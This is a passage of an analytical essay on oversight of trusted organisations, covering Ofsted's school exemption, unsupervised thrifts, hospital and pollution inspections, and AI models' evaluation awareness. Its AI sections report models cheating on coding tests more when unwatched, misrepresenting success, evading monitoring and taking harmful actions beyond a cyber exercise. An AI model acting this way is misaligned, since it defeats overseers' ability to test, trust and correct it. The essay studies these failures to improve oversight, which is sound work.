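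When the exemption began, 3,900 schools were rated outstanding. Over the next eight years, about 1,900 of them lost that grade, usually after a risk assessment prompted an inspection. Another 570 kept it after an inspection, and 1,400 kept it because nobody inspected them. Meanwhile, 1,500 other schools gained it, which left about 3,400 exempt schools at the end. Of these, 43% had gone at least ten years without a graded inspection, and a further 38% had gone between five and ten.

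The exemption saved less work than one might expect, very roughly 320 visits a year. Inspecting 3,400 schools every five years would take 680 visits a year, and Ofsted still made about 360 a year to exempt schools (2,900 over the eight years). For comparison, Ofsted carried out 5,558 inspections of all kinds in 2018/19.

### What inspectors found when they returned

Ofsted resumed routine inspections in September 2021. In the first school year, it carried out graded inspections at 371 schools that had been exempt, on average more than 13 years after their last one. Only 17% stayed outstanding, while 62% became good and 21% fell to one of the two lowest grades, "requires improvement" and "inadequate". Officials had assessed the risk at all these schools many times without finding enough cause for a visit.

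Amanda Spielman, the chief inspector, said the results "show that removing a school from scrutiny does not make it better", as Whittaker reported. She may have been right, but the results can't prove it, because inspectors in 2021 applied different standards from those of 2008. A school could have taught just as well as before and still lost its grade. Ofsted had introduced new inspection frameworks in 2015 and 2019, and the second put more emphasis on the curriculum and made the top grade harder to get. Of the exempt schools, 82% had not been inspected under either framework. For about a fifth, the last inspection had been a "reduced tariff" inspection, a lighter type that Ofsted used from 2006 to 2009.

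Ofsted also started with the schools that had gone longest without inspection, so the 371 were not typical of all exempt schools. Some heads also thought the timing was unfair because inspectors made too little allowance for the pandemic.

Many of the schools also had new heads and governors. Inspectors' reports on the downgraded schools noted that judgements reflected changes "at any point since the last inspection", according to Schools Week's *Outstanding schools not inspected for 15 years downgraded in first Ofsted reports*. This is a good reason not to blame the current head for a lower grade, but it strengthens the case for regular inspection, because if a school declined under a head who left in 2014, an inspector should have found out that year.

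The higher standard for the top grade explains a fall from outstanding to good more easily than a fall below good. Among formerly exempt primary schools, 21% fell below good, compared with 10% of all primary schools at their most recent inspection. For secondary schools, the figures were 21% and 20%. Ofsted warns that these are not like-for-like comparisons, since many of the national grades were old too. Even so, it is surprising that primary schools once given the top grade did worse than average.

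Exam results provide a partial check on the inspectors' judgements. FFT Education Datalab's *Previously outstanding secondary schools* (2022) compared the new grades with Progress 8, a measure of how much pupils improve during secondary school. Scores at schools that inspectors now judged inadequate differed clearly from those at schools that stayed outstanding, so the worst of the new grades probably reflected real problems and not just a change in what inspectors were looking for.

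The best available comparison comes from ungraded inspections, short visits that check whether a school still deserves its existing grade. Ofsted's *Main findings* (2024) reports that on these visits in 2023/24, inspectors doubted the top grade at 38% of formerly exempt schools and 26% of outstanding schools that had never been exempt. With around 180 schools in each group, chance would rarely produce so large a gap. But the groups also differ in the kinds of school they contain, because nursery and special schools never had the exemption. The comparison suggests that the exemption did some harm, but much less than the headline figure of 83% losing their grade might imply.

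### What the risk assessments missed

Ofsted's risk assessments were supposed to make routine visits unnecessary by identifying the schools that had declined. Near the end of the exemption, a target to inspect 10% of exempt schools each year unintentionally tested how well the assessments worked. Schools Week's *Twofold rise in secondaries losing outstanding rating under Ofsted clampdown* reports that the number of exempt schools inspected rose from 149 in 2017/18 to 382 in 2018/19.

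The share of schools losing the top grade rose from 67% to 84% with the extra visits. If officials had been ranking schools accurately, it should have fallen, because the first 149 schools would have included most of the worst cases and the extra visits would have reached schools with fewer problems.

The schools that passed the risk assessments later did about as badly as those that had failed them. Ofsted's *State-funded schools inspections and outcomes as at 31 August 2020* (2020) shows that only 16% of the exempt schools inspected in 2018/19, and 15% of those inspected in 2019/20, kept their grade. Of the schools that Ofsted left until 2021/22, 17% kept theirs.

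The assessments did better at finding serious decline. In 2018/19, 28% of the exempt schools that inspectors visited fell below good, compared with 21% of those inspected in 2021/22. The inspection framework changed between those years, so the difference may not be reliable, but it makes sense, because a collapse in exam results or a series of complaints is easier to see from an office than weak teaching in subjects that few pupils take. FFT Education Datalab found that the Progress 8 scores of good schools overlapped substantially with those of schools that required improvement, and that the inspectors' view of a school's leadership seemed critical to its grade.

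Inspectors can be wrong too, so a disagreement between them and the data doesn't show which was mistaken. But Ofsted could have discovered the disagreement earlier by visiting some schools its data had not flagged.

One comparison in the 2020 statistics makes the exemption look worse than it was. Outstanding schools that were never exempt, such as special schools and nurseries, kept the grade in 93% of inspections in 2018/19 and 84% in 2019/20. But most of their routine inspections were ungraded, and could change the grade only if inspectors found serious concerns and converted the visit into a full inspection.

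### Later results and the end of overall grades

Schools kept the top grade more often in each of the next two years. The table includes a few schools that were never exempt.

| School year | Graded inspections of outstanding schools | Stayed outstanding | Became good | Fell below good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | 419 | 16% | 61% | 22% |
| 2022/23 | 579 | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| 2023/24 | 1,214 | 39% | 55% | 6% |

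Among the formerly exempt schools alone, 20% kept the top grade in 2022/23, according to Ofsted's *Main findings* (2023). Whittaker's *More 'outstanding' schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?* (November 2024) reported 40% for 2023/24.

Ofsted told Whittaker there was "no clear reason" for the rise, but said the events it had held to explain the new framework might have helped. John Jerrim, an education researcher at University College London, suggested the rise might reflect the decision to start with the schools that had gone longest without inspection. He also said he would not be surprised if inspectors had become more reluctant to downgrade schools. A coroner had ruled in 2023 that an inspection contributed to the death of a head teacher, Ruth Perry, and a former senior inspector had "little doubt" that the aftermath affected the figures. The head of one academy trust thought schools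 do badly under any new framework until they learn to "play the game".

Schools previously graded good also improved, although they had never been exempt. In 2021/22, 39% of those that had a graded inspection fell below good, and by 2023/24 only 22% did. Something other than the length of the gap must have raised results across the system, whether easier inspections, better preparation or recovery from the pandemic. Jerrim's first explanation is therefore not the whole story, which weakens the results as evidence that grades become less reliable with age.

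Over the three years, 30% of outstanding schools kept the grade at a graded inspection. Ofsted's *Main findings* (2025) confirms that by August 2025 inspectors had visited every school that was open in April 2021, but there is no final figure for the exempt schools because Ofsted stopped giving schools an overall grade in September 2024.

Since November 2025, school report cards have graded each area of a school's work separately, on a five-point scale from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional" (NEU, *Navigating the Ofsted inspection framework*). Even the best grades do not exempt a school from inspection. According to Ofsted's *Inspection information for state-funded schools* (2026), inspectors visit most schools about once every four years. By law, a school must be inspected again within five years of the end of the school year in which its last inspection took place, so the longest possible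 gap is nearly six years.

Ofsted still gives weaker schools more attention. According to The Key's *Frequency of Ofsted inspections*, schools whose last ungraded inspection raised doubts can expect a full inspection after about two and a half years, and those graded "urgent improvement" in any area get a monitoring visit every term. The rules may soon change again. *Some Ofsted reforms could happen 'really quickly', says Oliver* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) reported on 18 November 2026 that the education secretary was planning further reforms but had not confirmed when they would take effect.

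### How fast a grade goes stale

The first year's results allow a rough estimate of how long an overseer can rely on a grade. Suppose that the same fraction of outstanding schools, r, would still deserve the grade after each additional year. If 17% still deserve it after 13 years, then

r¹³ = 0.17, so r = 0.17^(1/13) ≈ 0.873

About 13% of the remaining grades go stale each year. At that rate, a quarter are stale after about 2.1 years and half after about 5.1 years (ln(0.5)/ln(0.873)).

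The table shows what this would mean for different inspection intervals. The last column assumes that the inspectorate spreads its visits evenly, so that at any moment some schools have just had an inspection and others are about to have one.

| Time between inspections | Grades that are stale by the next visit | Grades that are stale at any given time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 24% | 12% |
| 4 years | 42% | 23% |
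| 5 years | 49% | 27% |
| 13 years | 83% | 53% |

These numbers are only an illustration, because the calculation treats every lost grade as a decline in the school. If half of the schools that lost the grade did so only because the standard had risen, 58.5% would have kept it under the old standard. The annual loss would then be about 4%, and a quarter of the grades would be out of date after seven years.

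The formula also assumes a steady rate of loss. Grades may instead have stayed accurate for a decade and then become outdated all at once when the 2019 framework took effect. In that case, more frequent visits before 2019 would have found little, and the overseer's mistake would have been to let schools keep a grade earned under an easier standard.

The estimate may be too high because the 371 schools had gone longest without a visit. But they had also passed every risk assessment, and leaving out schools that had already lost the grade after failing one makes the estimate too low for outstanding schools as a whole.

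The 2023/24 results give a rough check on the formula. Schools that went straight to a graded inspection that year had generally gone at least eight years without one, so the formula predicts that no more than 34% would keep the grade. About 40% did, which means either the formula underestimates how many schools keep the grade or inspectors had become more lenient.

An overseer should also decide which kind of decline matters. If it cares only about schools that fall below good, fewer than 2% do so each year, and it would take about 16 years for a quarter to do so. That rate would justify fairly long intervals between inspections if the only danger were slightly less impressive teaching, but not where safety is at risk. Inspectors found that safeguarding, the arrangements to protect children from harm, was ineffective at 3% of the 371 schools, or about 11 schools where nobody had checked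 for more than a decade.

### Savings banks without supervisors

The school results cannot separate the effect of missing inspections from the effects of everything else that changed over 13 years. Better evidence comes from thrifts, American savings banks that mainly made home loans. In 1983 an office move left hundreds of them almost without supervision. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) examines how they responded.

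The office supervised thrifts in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. That September it moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018), an earlier version of the study, reports that 37 of the 48 people in the office's supervision division resigned instead of moving. Only two field supervisors remained, and they divided almost 500 thrifts between them. Supervision took about two years to return to normal.

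The researchers compared changes at these thrifts with changes at thrifts in other regions that followed the same federal rules. By the end of 1985, the thrifts without normal supervision had raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by about 7 percentage points more than the others. They also grew 15% to 21% faster.

An oil boom and bust in Texas and Louisiana could have caused this, so the researchers also compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, which had a different supervisor and similarly little oil. Arkansas thrifts still took more risk than Missouri's. Commercial banks in the five states, which had other supervisors, showed no such change. When 250 supervisors and examiners arrived from other regions in early 1986 for a six-week inspection drive, the thrifts stopped adding to their risks.

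Thrifts that had plenty of capital when the office moved increased their risky investments as much as thrifts that had little. So an entry test based on financial strength would not have identified the thrifts that would stay cautious without supervision, although stronger thrifts could absorb bigger losses.

The unsupervised thrifts also reported capital ratios (capital as a share of assets) 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points higher than those of thrifts elsewhere. They achieved this with items such as goodwill, which count as capital in the accounts but do little to cover losses. Without these items, their capital ratios had fallen by about one percentage point. An overseer who waited for a bad capital ratio before visiting would have stayed away while the thrifts were becoming more fragile.

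Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk raised a thrift's chance of failing by about five percentage points. Across the region, that means roughly 24 additional failures, which cost the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion. They call this calculation naive because it assumes that risk and failure were linked in the five states as they were elsewhere. Thrifts that failed in this region were also about three times as likely to have been short of capital a year beforehand, which suggests that supervisors closed insolvent thrifts later there.

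The effects would not be the same size in schools. A thrift's owners kept the profits if a gamble succeeded, and government insurance covered the deposits if it failed. Head teachers have no such incentive. The thrifts had also not earned their freedom from supervision. But the study shows that missing supervision can itself cause harm, and that two years is long enough for the harm to become serious.

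*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) studied later American banks that received more attention from supervisors because they were among the largest in their region. These banks held less risky loans than similar banks, but did not grow more slowly or make less profit. This is evidence against the idea that more supervision would just have made the thrifts too timid. It also weakens the argument that inspection is mainly a burden on good performers, at least in banking.

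### Setting an expiry date

The simplest protection against stale results is a maximum interval between visits that applies to everyone, however good their record. It doesn't depend on data that may be misleading, and it stops officials from repeatedly postponing a visit because other organisations seem more urgent. The interval should be shorter where harm can build up quickly. Four years may be reasonable for a school whose exam results are public, but it would have been far too long for the thrifts.

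For routine checks, an overseer can make a short visit first and carry out a full inspection only if the visit raises concerns. In 2023/24, Ofsted carried out 555 graded inspections of good or outstanding schools where an ungraded inspection had raised concerns, and only 26% fell below good. Ofsted thinks the early warning may have helped the others to improve quickly, though some of the concerns may have been mistaken.

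The overseer should also visit a random sample of trusted organisations every year. Suppose Ofsted had inspected 100 exempt schools a year at random, about 3% of the total, and found that 20 no longer deserved the grade. The true share among all exempt schools would then probably have been between 12% and 28%. That range is wide, but it would have been enough to show, years before 2020, that many exempt schools no longer deserved the grade. A sudden rise after the new framework arrived in 2019 would have suggested that the higher standard was the cause. Nobody can now separate the effect of that standard from gradual decline.

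A random sample also tests the risk assessments. If schools chosen at random do as badly as schools chosen by the data, the overseer knows that the data are not helping to find weak schools. Random visits also keep some of the deterrent effect, because any school might be next. In Harrington's model, that effect disappears when inspectors never visit trusted firms. But a sample cannot replace the maximum interval between inspections, because at 100 visits a year the average school would wait 34 years for a visit.

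Some changes should bring the next visit forward. The exemption applied to the school, but inspectors had largely judged the work of the people running it. When a head leaves, the old grade becomes much weaker evidence, so a short visit about a year later would be sensible. Under its current guidance, Ofsted treats many reorganised schools as new and usually inspects them in their third year, but the guidance doesn't list a new head as a reason for an earlier inspection. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to a new head is a new version of the underlying model.

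New activities matter for the same reason. Shortly before the Dallas move, Congress had allowed thrifts to make the kinds of property investment they then expanded so quickly. Years of careful home lending were poor evidence of how they would handle commercial property, so a supervisor should have watched the thrifts more closely at that point, even if every one had an excellent record.

### The five-year review of advanced foundation trusts

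NHS England's plan to review advanced foundation trusts every five years is much safer than the school exemption, because it sets a date. On the illustrative figures for schools, about half of the results would be stale after five years, but advanced trusts also have quarterly ratings and annual reviews, so they are monitored much more closely than exempt schools were. Five years is therefore a defensible maximum gap between full reassessments.

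The arrangements for an earlier review are weaker. They depend on a sustained decline, which someone has to notice first, and this repeats part of the mistake made with the schools. A trust could replace its chief executive and most of its board in its second year without triggering a review. NHS England should treat such a change as a reason to repeat the parts of the entry test that concern leadership, especially the interviews with senior clinicians.

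It should also start random reviews once there are enough advanced trusts to make them useful. Seven had been approved by early December 2026, so a sample would reveal little about the group, and officials can easily keep in touch with every trust. If all of England's roughly 200 trusts held the status, a five-year cycle would mean about 40 full reviews a year, twice the yearly number of new approvals needed to reach the 2035 target. Officials with that workload would be tempted to approve renewals from paperwork alone. A few thorough visits to trusts chosen at random would show whether the paper reviews were missing anything.

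## Testing whether good conduct depends on being watched

Visits and reviews show how an organisation behaves when it knows it is being watched. An overseer who scales them back assumes the organisation will behave much the same without them. That assumption can be wrong even if the organisation is as capable as ever.

An organisation under oversight may have a good record partly because it behaves better when someone is observing it. Harrington's firms, which comply only while watched, are an extreme case. The overseer may also have been correcting the organisation's errors. If regional officials reopen an NHS trust's plan every year and remove its worst assumptions, the trust's plans will look sound partly because of the officials' work. If staff fix an AI agent's mistakes before paying an invoice, the payment records will contain few errors, however careless the agent was.

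An overseer can deal with hidden corrections by keeping and judging the first version of each plan or invoice. The effect of observation is harder to measure because it requires knowing what happens when the overseer isn't there. Researchers have measured it in a few cases where an independent record covered both watched and unwatched periods.

### Hospital deaths during inspection weeks

The Joint Commission accredits American hospitals through unannounced visits. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during the week of a visit with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before or after. The study covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012 and, according to Healthcare Dive, 1.7 million patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans.

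Hospitals did not choose the week of the inspection, so the two groups of patients should have been about equally ill. HealthExec's *Mortality improves during surprise Joint Commission inspections* reports that patient characteristics, reasons for admission and the number of admissions were nearly identical.

AcademyHealth reports that in ordinary weeks 7.21% of patients died within 30 days of admission, compared with 7.03% in inspection weeks, or about one fewer death for every 560 patients. To check whether this was due to chance, the researchers shuffled the visit dates at random 1,000 times. The real difference was larger than 99.5% of those from the shuffled dates. In major teaching hospitals, the death rate fell further in inspection weeks, from 6.41% to 5.93%.

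These gaps are small, so an overseer who judged the average hospital by its death rate during an inspection would have been almost right. But the researchers estimated that large teaching hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths a year by being as vigilant all year as they were during inspections.

The true effect of observation may also be larger than the measured one. If staff expected a visit, or stayed careful for a while after it, the neighbouring weeks were better than normal too. The average could also hide a few hospitals that changed a great deal, because a single hospital has too few patients to reveal a difference of this size.

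It isn't clear what staff did differently. Barnett suggested that scrutiny makes people more aware of operational problems, but the study found no significant change in its other measures of patient safety. An overseer relying on those measures would have concluded that being watched made no difference.

### Air pollution on unmonitored days

Hospital staff learn of a Joint Commission visit only when it begins. American polluters, however, can find out in advance when air quality will be measured, because many monitors under the Clean Air Act take readings on only one day in six and the EPA publishes the dates online.

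Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to find that air quality in the monitored areas was significantly worse on the other five days. Slashdot's *Poorly Devised Regulation Lets Firms Pollute With Abandon* (2021) gives the average difference as 1.6%, based on readings around 1,200 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013. After officials retired a monitor, pollution on its old monitoring days promptly rose to match the other days, which is strong evidence that the schedule caused the gap.

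The polluters that responded to the schedule must have changed their behaviour by much more than the 1.6% average, because the satellites measured all the pollution in an area, including pollution from traffic and other sources unaffected by the schedule. The American Economic Association notes that the areas with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of wood product manufacturing and mining.

The gap was also concentrated in periods of high pollution, when a city was most at risk of breaking the federal standard, so the monitors were least reliable when officials most needed them. Zou suspects that local governments, which have their own reasons to want clean readings, helped coordinate the reductions, because cities issued more air quality warnings on monitored days.

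Oil & Gas Watch describes a September 2025 report that found a larger difference. At sites that take readings every third day, soot was 9% higher on the days without readings. Nearly 36% of all sites that monitor intermittently had worse air, on average, on their days off. That 36% is evidence of a problem only if the report counted just the sites with a clear difference, because about half of the sites would have worse air on those days by chance alone. The report did not accuse any particular site of cheating, but it recommended limiting who receives the monitoring schedule.

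Keeping checks secret would not help where the organisation being checked also runs the monitor. In *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether local pollution monitors tended to stop working on days when officials had forecast high pollution. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on those days. The researchers examined more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. An overseer should therefore control when checks happen as well as who knows about them.

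### AI models that suspect a test

Developers and governments test AI models before release and must then predict how they will behave in real work. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, makes that prediction harder.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI developer Anthropic. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.)

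In all but 4% of cases, the model raised the possibility that it was being tested. This is a serious problem for the evaluators because it leaves them almost nothing to compare those cases with. But it doesn't show that the model behaves worse outside tests. A model can consider that it might be in a test, decide that it probably isn't, and carry on as it would have anyway. It might also raise the same suspicion during real work, in which case its conduct in tests could be a good guide to its conduct there.

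Judging a figure like 96% requires knowing how often the model suspects a test when nobody is testing it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for the model Beam. In most of its safety tests, Beam mentioned being tested about as often as it did in response to prompts from real use. The exception was a test in which people tried to talk the model out of its safety rules, where some suspicion is reasonable.

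If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't suspect a test, as the Beam report acknowledges. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), for example, describes a model trained to behave differently depending on oversight. On one benchmark, the model's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 0% to 1% of cases, compared with 6% to 23% for the original model and a comparison model. An evaluator who trusted the model that mentioned tests least would have picked the one whose conduct depended on oversight.

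Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for awareness of being tested. Anthropic did this for transcripts of its own behavioural tests, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic judged that in 43% of the transcripts, Mythos 5.2 had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 36%.

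That is closer to what an overseer needs, because it connects awareness with conduct. But cheema complains that Anthropic published little or nothing about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because earned autonomy depends on whether a model acts the same way whatever it believes about being tested. A model could meet that standard even if it recognized every evaluation it faced.

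*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess the alignment of one leading model. The model voiced suspicion of being tested so often that the evaluator decided it couldn't draw conclusions.

### Telling the model that someone is watching

A more direct test is to give a model the same task with and without a statement that someone is watching, and compare what it does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports such a test on two other Anthropic models, using a task with an obvious way to cheat. The added line said the model was in a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

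In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models 20 small programming tasks. Each task came with five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the written instructions, so no honest solution could pass them all. In half the attempts, they told the model that a human auditor would review every change to its files. They identified cheating from the finished code, so they could measure it equally well with and without the warning.

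| Model | What the researchers told it | Cheated without the statement | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | This is a benchmark | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | This is a benchmark | 34% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | An auditor will review changes | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | An auditor will review changes | 95% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | An auditor will review changes | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | An auditor will review changes | 68% | 70% |
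| Gemini 3.6 Flash | An auditor will review changes | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | An auditor will review changes | 0% | 0% |

Some of these gaps are far larger than those for hospitals or air pollution, but they vary so much between models that a result for one is little help in predicting the next. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 are successive versions of the same product, yet only 5.2 changed its behaviour much. An overseer would have to repeat the measurement whenever the developer updated the model.

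The evidence is also tentative. peralice did the work in a couple of days and tried only one added line. In Ozer and Nti's planned test, which combined five models, the auditor's effect was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing several hypotheses. Their results for individual models were exploratory, and they added Kimi and Gemini later. With 60 attempts in each condition, they could reliably detect only drops of about 25 percentage points or more for a model like DeepSeek, so its similar scores don't prove that it ignores auditors.

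Both experiments may miss part of the gap, because a model might suspect a test even when nobody mentions one. Fable 5.2 cheated very rarely on most of the tasks built as traps, which made it look more honest than it was. When peralice tried it on a programming task that was flawed by accident, it exploited the flaws.

Asking models how they would behave is no substitute for measuring what they do. In Ozer and Nti's study, GPT-5.6 never chose a dishonest shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas, but it cheated in 86% of the programming tasks. Clearer instructions reduced cheating more than the warning about an auditor did. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the written instructions took priority over a contradictory test, all seven models stopped cheating. An overseer who finds an agent behaving badly when unwatched should therefore check whether its instructions are clear before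 paying for more surveillance.

Observation can also change what a model writes without changing what it does. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was reading it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), by contrast, telling models that someone was observing their reasoning barely changed how often they admitted to noticing hints planted in questions. The rate rose from 20.7% to 21.8%, which could easily be chance.

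### When a model thinks real people are simulated

Models don't always behave better when they are aware of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which researchers made models more or less likely to treat a situation as a test. The effect on safety varied in size and direction from model to model.

An incident during AISI's testing shows how suspicion can make conduct worse. AISI gave Mythos 5, a predecessor of Mythos 5.2, a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

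In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, if the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief therefore can't fully excuse what it did.

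Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being evaluated. Only gains from better training would carry over to unobserved work, so anyone deciding how much freedom to give the newer models needs to know which explanation is right.

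Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad conduct as important evidence even if the model seemed to think the situation was simulated. This is sensible, because a model that harms people it wrongly believes to be simulated is dangerous in real work. Evaluators should not give the same weight to good conduct in a test the model has recognised, because it reveals little about what the model would do elsewhere.

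### Estimating the gap with random checks

An overseer can measure the effect of observation in its own scheme by choosing at random which work to watch. Suppose a business wants to know whether its AI agent prepares invoices more carefully when a person will approve them. It randomly divides the invoices into two groups, telling the agent that a person will review each payment in one group and letting it pay the other without review. Some weeks later, without notice, an auditor who doesn't know which group each invoice was in checks what the agent originally proposed.

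If the agent made more mistakes in the second group, it was more careful when watched. Checking the original proposals keeps the reviewers' corrections out of the comparison. Random assignment matters because staff usually choose suspicious-looking invoices to review, so reviewed work would otherwise contain more errors even if watching had no effect.

The number of cases needed depends on the two failure rates, p1 and p2. For each group it is approximately

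n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices: a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size if it is real (80% power). For failure rates of 2% and 1%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 cases in each group.

| Failure rate unwatched | Failure rate watched | Cases needed in each group | Failures expected in both groups together |
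|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 7% | 31 | 13 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 | 65 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 | 69 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 | 71 |
| 0.002% | 0.001% | 2,350,000 | 71 |

A rate of 2% is realistic for AI agents. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In around 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in a similar share it evaded monitoring. A company with that many sessions could split them into two groups of 4,300, which is more than enough to detect a halving of either rate.

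Detecting smaller effects takes far more data. Detecting the difference between death rates of 7.21% and 7.03% would take about 320,000 patients in each group, so no single hospital could run this test on deaths. An auditor who misses half of all failures would also double the number of cases required, because rates of 2% and 1% would be recorded as 1% and 0.5%. The formula also treats every case as independent. If an agent makes the same mistake on every invoice from one supplier, a thousand of those invoices provide little more evidence than one.

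### Rare failures and recognisable checks

The last column of the table shows why this method suits only minor failures. Detecting a halving of the failure rate takes about 70 failures in total, however rare the failure is. A business can tolerate 70 slightly wrong invoices, but nobody should wait for 70 patients to die, or for 70 payments to empty the company's account, to find out whether an agent is more careful when watched.

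An overseer has to test for severe failures with staged scenarios, in which nothing real is at stake, and these are the easiest tests for an AI model to recognise. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some suspicion may be unavoidable, because many of the risks evaluators care about arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody currently gives to AI models. Even if the files and tools look authentic, a model that knows this has good reason to suspect that such a task is a test.

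An agent that sometimes recognises checks can make the effect of observation look smaller than it is, and the error grows as it recognises more of them. Suppose an agent fails in 2% of its ordinary work and 1% of the checks it recognises, and that it recognises nine checks out of ten. The overseer will measure a failure rate of 1.1% in checks it thinks are secret, compared with 1% in openly supervised work. That difference is a tenth of the true effect, and the overseer would need about 163,000 cases in each group to detect it. If the agent recognised every check, no number of cases would reveal the effect.

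One way around this is to build tests from real work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes running a new model on a sample of past users' requests to predict how often it will misbehave after release. The researchers compared these predictions with how GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 behaved in use. In 8 of the 11 cases where the rate of a problem had changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the new rate better than assuming no change. It did so in only 3 of the 9 cases with smaller changes. The method is therefore useful for spotting large shifts, but it can detect only problems common enough to appear in the sample.

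Audits of finished work avoid the problem of recognition more completely. When an auditor picks invoices at random after the agent has paid them, the agent cannot tell from the task which ones will be picked. It may still know that audits happen, so the result shows how it behaves under occasional random auditing, not how it would behave without any. This is fine if the audits continue, but if the overseer drops them to save money, it can no longer rely on the failure rate they measured.

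## Taking autonomy back

An overseer that finds a trusted organisation in decline needs some way to take its autonomy back. Many schemes are weakest here, because either nobody has the power to withdraw it or the officials who have the power hardly ever use it. Virginia's universities went through six rounds of assessment without an outright refusal. Foundation trusts have had both problems. At first nobody could turn one back into an ordinary NHS trust. The regulator then had that power for a short time but didn't use it, and since 2012 nobody has had it.

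### A power that Monitor never used

Monitor, which regulated foundation trusts, could always take steps short of removing a trust's foundation status. On 3 March 2009, 13 months after approving Mid Staffordshire as a foundation trust, it appointed an interim chair and required the trust to accept an interim chief executive it chose (Monitor, *Mid Staffs*, 2009). The chair was resigning and the chief executive was expected to leave. Monitor acted partly because of the danger of leaving both posts empty, so it didn't first have to prove that either person had caused the poor care.

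The Health Act 2009 then gave Monitor the power to de-authorise a failing foundation trust, turning it back into an ordinary trust that ministers could direct. The health secretary could ask Monitor to use this power. In February 2010 Robert Francis, in the first of his two inquiries into Mid Staffordshire, recommended that the health secretary, Andy Burnham, consider asking Monitor to do so.

Even so, Francis was wary of the idea. He worried that a change of status could distract managers from urgent improvements, and that the loss of flexibility could slow those improvements (Russell, 2010). He suggested keeping the option in reserve in case progress stalled. Burnham said he would "not hesitate" to start the process if he thought it necessary.

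Francis had a point, because changing a hospital's legal status doesn't give it more nurses. But nobody had decided how little progress, by what date, would justify de-authorisation. Monitor never de-authorised any trust. Mid Staffordshire was still a foundation trust when administrators took it over in 2013, and its two hospitals passed to neighbouring trusts the following year.

By then the Health and Social Care Act 2012, passed under the coalition government, had repealed the power. The Act also provided for the abolition of ordinary NHS trusts, because ministers expected every trust to gain foundation status. A failing trust would then have had no lower status to return to. The abolition never took effect, but the current scheme could face the same problem. If every trust is to hold advanced status by 2035, officials must still keep a lower status available for those that lose it.

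The 2012 Act let Monitor replace the directors of badly governed foundation trusts, but only as a transitional measure. Ministers thought each trust's governors would soon be able to hold its board to account without outside help. In June 2026, the health minister Karin Smyth told MPs that this had still not happened after more than 13 years (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 35*, 2026).

### Tighter control for every trust

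Central control returned in the 2010s for good and bad performers alike. From 2016/17, NHS Improvement, which had absorbed Monitor, set each trust an annual financial target called a control total. A foundation trust could legally refuse its target, but it then lost its share of a £1.8 billion support fund. The Health and Care Act 2022 later let NHS England cap an individual foundation trust's capital spending.

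Some of these controls have lasted. NHS Providers complains that "blanket restrictions" still limit foundation trusts' legal powers, and notes that the government's promise to lift restrictions seems to cover only high performers. The Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026) says that central control of the NHS has tightened over recent decades, and that the new Health Bill would also let ministers cap foundation trusts' day-to-day spending.

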